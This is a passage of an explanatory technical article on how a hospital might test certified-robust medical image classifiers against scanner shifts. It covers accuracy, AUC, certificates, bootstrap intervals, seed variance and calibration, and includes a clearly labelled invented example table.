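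It would therefore help to have both measures for the same classifier on the same rotated, scaled and blurred images. No published study seems to report both, and a search in October 2026 found only partial matches. The *TSS* paper gives certified accuracy for all three changes, but no AUC. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* reports AUC for unaltered images, but for blurred images it reports only how well the predictions hold up under random corruption. *CalCErt* (2026) extends certificates to calibration in medical images, but against an attacker's changes rather than natural ones.

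Alhamoud and colleagues came closest to comparing the drops in accuracy and AUC when they certified classifiers on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital. Certified accuracy fell there by about the same amount whether the certificate covered sideways shifts or more general deformations. The task has two classes, so they could also have calculated an AUC for each hospital from the vote shares they already had. Without those AUCs, we can't tell how much of the lost certified accuracy a new threshold would have restored.

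## How should a certified classifier be tested before deployment?

A hospital can measure certified accuracy and AUC on the same shifted images for its own classifier. The test has six steps:

1. List the shifts expected at the site, with a range for each, such as tilts of up to 5 degrees.
2. Fix the operating threshold, the norm and the certified radius, using separate images.
3. Apply each shift at several severities to the same test images. At each severity, measure accuracy, AUC, certified accuracy and the recoverable loss (the accuracy that a new threshold would restore).
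4. Add a transformation certificate for the whole range wherever a method exists.
5. Retrain the classifier from several random seeds and repeat the measurements.
6. Confirm the results on images collected at the site.

A hospital has to choose its threshold and radius before it sees the shifted results. If it picks the threshold afterwards, it will measure a higher accuracy than it gets in use, and if it picks the radius afterwards, it can choose one at which its preferred classifier scores best.

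### Which shifts to test

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a useful starting point because it matches corruptions, each at five severities, to 12 datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The chest X-ray list has JPEG compression, pixelation, four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and gamma (a correction that mostly affects the mid-greys). The list for tissue slides includes stain deposits and air bubbles, and the list for skin photographs includes the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. None of the lists includes rotation or scaling, so a hospital whose patients sometimes stand at a tilt would need to add them. The hospital should also set its own severity ranges. In one example from the paper, brightness increases by 10% at the mildest severity and 90% at the highest, and a well-maintained scanner may never come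 near a 90% increase.

The shift also has to leave the diagnosis unchanged. Colour helps doctors diagnose skin lesions, so *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) trained its skin classifiers only on flipped and rotated images, without altering the colours. A strong colour change in a test could make the original label wrong.

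Testing only on unaltered images can favour the wrong network. Di Salvo and colleagues compared five networks on 12 datasets. VGG16 had the highest average balanced accuracy on unaltered images, 80.5%, but averaged only 65.9% on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell less, from 78.9% to 72.0%.

A hospital may want to train on the shifts it expects, but it should keep at least one family of shifts, such as blur, out of training and use it for testing. Without any such training, a ResNet-18 had an average AUC of 0.841 on the corrupted images. Training on all the corruptions in the test raised this by 0.092. When the test used only families of corruption left out of training, the gain was 0.040, about the same as from a generic method of altering training images (0.039). More than half of the improvement therefore depended on having seen the same kind of corruption in training.

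### An illustrative results table

Suppose the hospital tests a smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ on 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without. The classifier flags a patient if more than half of the votes are for pneumonia, and certified accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 radius of 0.125. For the last row, the hospital collects X-rays from 200 sick and 200 healthy patients on its new scanner. The numbers are invented.

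| Test images | Accuracy | AUC | Recoverable loss | Certified accuracy | Proved right over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 0.98 | 0 | 84% | |
| Darker by 10 grey levels | 92% | 0.98 | 1 point | 82% | 89% |
| Darker by 20 grey levels | 84% | 0.98 | 9 points | 74% | 81% |
| Mild blur | 90% | 0.97 | 0 | 79% | no certificate |
| Strong blur | 79% | 0.87 | 0 | 62% | no certificate |
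| Rotated by 5° | 92% | 0.98 | 0 | 82% | 84% |
| Rotated by 10° | 88% | 0.96 | 0 | 76% | 70% |
| Collected at the site | 84% | 0.94 | 3 points | 70% | not possible |

The classifier correctly classifies unaltered images from 930 of the 1,000 patients. For 840 of those 930, no pixel change within the radius can alter the answer. For the other 90, the vote is too close to certify.

Darkening the images by 10 levels lowers accuracy by one point, and a new threshold would restore it. The last column shows that the classifier is proven right on 89% of patients at every level of darkening from 0 to 10. The three-point gap between this and 92% could come from patients the classifier gets wrong at some level in between, or from patients for whom the proof was too loose.

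At 20 levels, accuracy falls by 9 points while AUC stays at 0.98. The hospital could recover the lost accuracy by setting a separate threshold for scanners that produce images this dark, but it would then have to recompute the certificates.

Mild blur lowers performance by three points and strong blur by 14, and changing the threshold recovers none of this loss. Repeating the X-ray or retraining the network might help. Certified accuracy falls by 22 points under strong blur, more than plain accuracy does, because the votes also become closer for many patients whose X-rays the classifier still labels correctly.

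Rotating images by 5 degrees lowers accuracy only slightly, and certified accuracy is 84% for all angles up to 5 degrees. At 10 degrees, measured accuracy is 88% but certified accuracy is only 70%. This gap has the same two possible causes as the gap for darkening.

The classifier loses 9 points on the images from the site, of which 3 are recoverable. This loss is larger than under any of the mild simulated shifts, perhaps because the new scanner both darkens and blurs images, or because the patients differ. The hospital should base its decision on this row and use the other rows to look for the cause.

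Both test sets in the example are half pneumonia cases. With unequal classes, the hospital should report balanced accuracy instead.

### How much of a difference could be chance?

An accuracy of 84% measured on 400 patients has a margin of error of about four points. The margin for AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, sick or healthy. An AUC of 0.94 has a margin of roughly 0.02 with 200 patients in each group, but roughly 0.05 with only 20 sick patients among the 400.

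A comparison between two classifiers, or between two versions of the images, is more precise when both are tested on the same patients. Suppose classifier A is right and B wrong on 40 of 1,000 X-rays, and B is right and A wrong on 15. A is then 2.5 points more accurate. If the two results are treated as coming from different patients, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the difference could be chance. A paired calculation uses only the 55 patients on whom the classifiers disagree, because the other 945 don't affect the difference. Its margin of error is 1.4 points, so A is very probably better.

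AUC has no such simple count, because each patient belongs to many pairs. The usual solution is the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both AUCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

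If a patient has several X-rays, they must be drawn together, because they aren't independent.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the bootstrap to compare scores that predict when a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong. AUC here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one. A score combining three signals had an AUC 0.042 lower than one combining two, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049, so the difference is clear. Two simpler scores differed by 0.0003, with an interval that included zero. The bootstrap redraws only the test images, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold after retraining.

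To measure recoverable loss, the hospital should choose the new threshold on half of the shifted images and measure the gain on the other half. Using the same images for both can overstate the gain, because the best threshold for a set of images is always at least as good on those images as the old one, even if nothing has shifted.

### What zero failures in 500 samples proves

For shifts without a transformation certificate, the hospital can apply the shift to an X-ray many times at random strengths and count the failures. *Probabilistic robustness* is the share of random changes under which the classifier stays correct. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in 500 independent samples is $(1-p)^{500}$. This equals 5% when

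$$p=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx0.006$$

Zero failures in 500 samples shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. If all 500 samples are versions of one X-ray, this result applies only to that X-ray and to the distribution from which the hospital drew the samples.

Suppose the classifier gets an X-ray wrong only at angles between 3.00 and 3.01 degrees, and the hospital tests it at 500 angles drawn uniformly at random between −5 and 5 degrees. The failure rate is 0.1%, so the test has a 61% chance of missing the bad angles. If the hospital then installs a holder that tilts every image by 3.005 degrees, the classifier will get that X-ray wrong every time. The classifier could not have received a transformation certificate for the range from −5 to 5 degrees, because a single bad angle rules it out.

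(Randomised smoothing also counts labels on random copies, but its certificate covers every change within the radius because it applies to the majority vote.)

Robustness to random changes can differ greatly from robustness to deliberate attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on 229 models. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 stayed correct under 97.64% of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but standard attacks fooled it on every image.

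The measure counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the change, which can hide a loss of accuracy. An adversarially trained network scored 99.63% under small random changes, but its accuracy on clean images was 83.8%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary network. Multiplying each network's score by its clean accuracy gives about 84% of all images classified correctly for the adversarially trained network and 93% for the ordinary one. With changes of up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network does much better, with about 80% correct compared with 45%.

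The result also depends on the kind of noise. For the same ordinary network and a limit of 0.12, Zhang and colleagues report 47% with uniform noise and 30% with Laplace noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the true distribution is rarely known, so they search a family of distributions for the one that causes the most failures. They prove that the resulting figure lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness for any distribution in the family. If the family includes every distribution, the figure equals worst-case robustness, because all the probability can fall on one change that causes a failure.

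*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applies the *PRBench* protocol to 7,180 test images of colorectal tissue.

| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brightness, one direction | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Brightness, the other direction | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 90.7%. If the protocol leaves out images the model misclassifies before blurring, as in *PRBench*, the model correctly classifies only about 36% of all images under motion blur, plus any that the blur corrects. The blur results are averages over the strengths the researchers chose, so a laboratory whose microscope rarely moves should expect better results.

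### Brightness certificates on small medical images

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, compared norm-ball certificates with certificates for brightness changes. They used 28 × 28 pixel chest X-rays and skin photographs from MedMNIST, with two small networks for each dataset. For each setting, they ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on 20 correctly classified images. Of the 640 runs, 416 proved that the label did not change, 145 found an image with a different label and 79 were undecided.

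For one of the pneumonia networks, the verifiers found 23 failures in 80 runs under brightness changes and 1 in 80 runs in the ℓ∞ balls. The researchers conclude that brightness changes expose more severe failures, but they tested brightness changes of up to 5 or 10 grey levels and ℓ∞ radii between 1 and 5. Brightening an image by up to 5 levels keeps it within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 5, so at equal sizes every brightness failure is also an ℓ∞ failure.

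Undecided cases should count as uncertified and not be dropped from the results. Marabou left 71 cases undecided after 120 seconds each. α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of them, and 62 turned out to be failures. (The paper's breakdown by verifier adds up to slightly different totals from the ones above.)

The certificates for skin images would be of little use to a doctor because the two skin classifiers labeled only 68.8% and 71.3% of test images correctly, slightly more than the 67% they would get by always giving the most common label.

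### Repeating the test over seeds

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST digits, changing only the random seed. They tried to certify 100 images for each network with α,β-CROWN, allowing five minutes per image.

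| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points. On a second task, recognising frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for accuracy and 5 to 12 points for the certified share.

The variation on MNIST is large partly because the certified share falls steeply at these radii. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, it drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase, so two networks whose curves are 0.001 apart in radius can differ by about 30 points at the same radius. Measuring at several radii would show how close the curves are.

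Le and Cao note that the standard deviations in their experiments exceed the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. This is a good reason to report confidence intervals, but it doesn't show that the improvements are due to chance, because Le and Cao's networks were not trained for certification. When Mao and colleagues tested certified training methods on MNIST, a new seed typically changed certified accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

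A hospital deploys one network, and that network's certificates hold regardless of how networks trained from other seeds perform. Variation between seeds matters if the hospital is comparing two training methods or plans to retrain every year. The hospital could also train ten networks and deploy the one with the highest certified accuracy, but it should then measure that network again on new images. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves to test whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars images, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83, depending on the radius. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result is inconclusive.

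### Cheaper certificates

Certifying 1,000 X-rays at eight severities, with 100,000 noisy copies each time, takes 800 million network runs, and each additional seed takes another 800 million. After deployment, the hospital may also want a certificate for every new patient. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of these certificates with a quick check. They compute full certificates for 200 to 500 unlabelled images, note which images fail, and set a confidence limit high enough that the check rarely approves such images. For a new image, the check adds noise once, runs the network once and approves the prediction if its confidence is above the limit.

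On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the check approved 56.1% of images using one network run per image, while full smoothing certified 70.1% using 1,950 runs per image. Both methods need another 50 runs per image to find the label. At a radius of 0.5, the check approved 29.0% and full smoothing certified 54.7%.

The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate. On average, an attacker can get the check to approve a changed label for at most 5% of images. Since the check approves only 56% of images, up to 9% of the approved answers could be unsafe. The rate can also be higher for a rare disease, because the 5% is an average over all patients. The method assumes that the images, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration images. If the hospital changed scanners, it would have to reset the limit, which takes a few hundred recent X-rays but no diagnoses.

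### Certifying confidence and declining to answer

If doctors rely on the classifier's confidence, the test should include calibration. *CalCErt* tries to bound how far an attacker can worsen calibration with a pixel change of ℓ2 size 0.1. It groups images by confidence and, for each group, adds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, an allowance for the small sample, and the most an attacker can change the confidence. Suppose a group of 200 images has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the gap is 0.05. The sample allowance is 0.10. If confidence changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, an attacker can change it by up to 0.05. The bound on the gap is then 0.20.

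The bound held for transformers of three sizes in 90% to 99% of the groups, across eight MedMNIST tasks and several kinds of attack. A strict proof would have fewer exceptions, but the method measures how fast the confidence changes only at each image and assumes the same rate throughout the ball around it, which may not be true. On three further datasets, whose test images differ from the calibration images, a ResNet-18 stayed within the bound for only 23% to 57% of the groups. The bound is therefore better treated as an estimate, especially after a shift.

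A classifier can also pass uncertain cases to a doctor. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati sets a rule for this with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The classifier answers only if its predicted probabilities are concentrated enough on one class. To choose the cut-off, the method tries several on labelled calibration images and computes an upper limit on the error rate among the accepted answers for each. Of the cut-offs with a limit below 5%, it keeps the one that accepts the most images. With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, the classifier answered for 846 at the best cut-off and got 15 of them wrong (1.8%). The upper limit is higher, at 4.0%, because it has to hold at once for all 315 rules in the comparison. On the test set, the classifier answered for 84.8% of images and was wrong on 2.05% of those. With 250 calibration images, it could answer for only 70.8%.

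Gogulapati tested *ShiftGuard* only on unshifted images, with one network and one seed. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same population as the calibration images. If a new scanner makes the network confidently wrong, the classifier will keep answering and the error rate can rise above 5%. The hospital would need labelled X-rays from the new scanner to choose the cut-off again. It could take them from the set it collects in the last step of the test, provided it sets aside X-rays from other patients to check the new cut-off.
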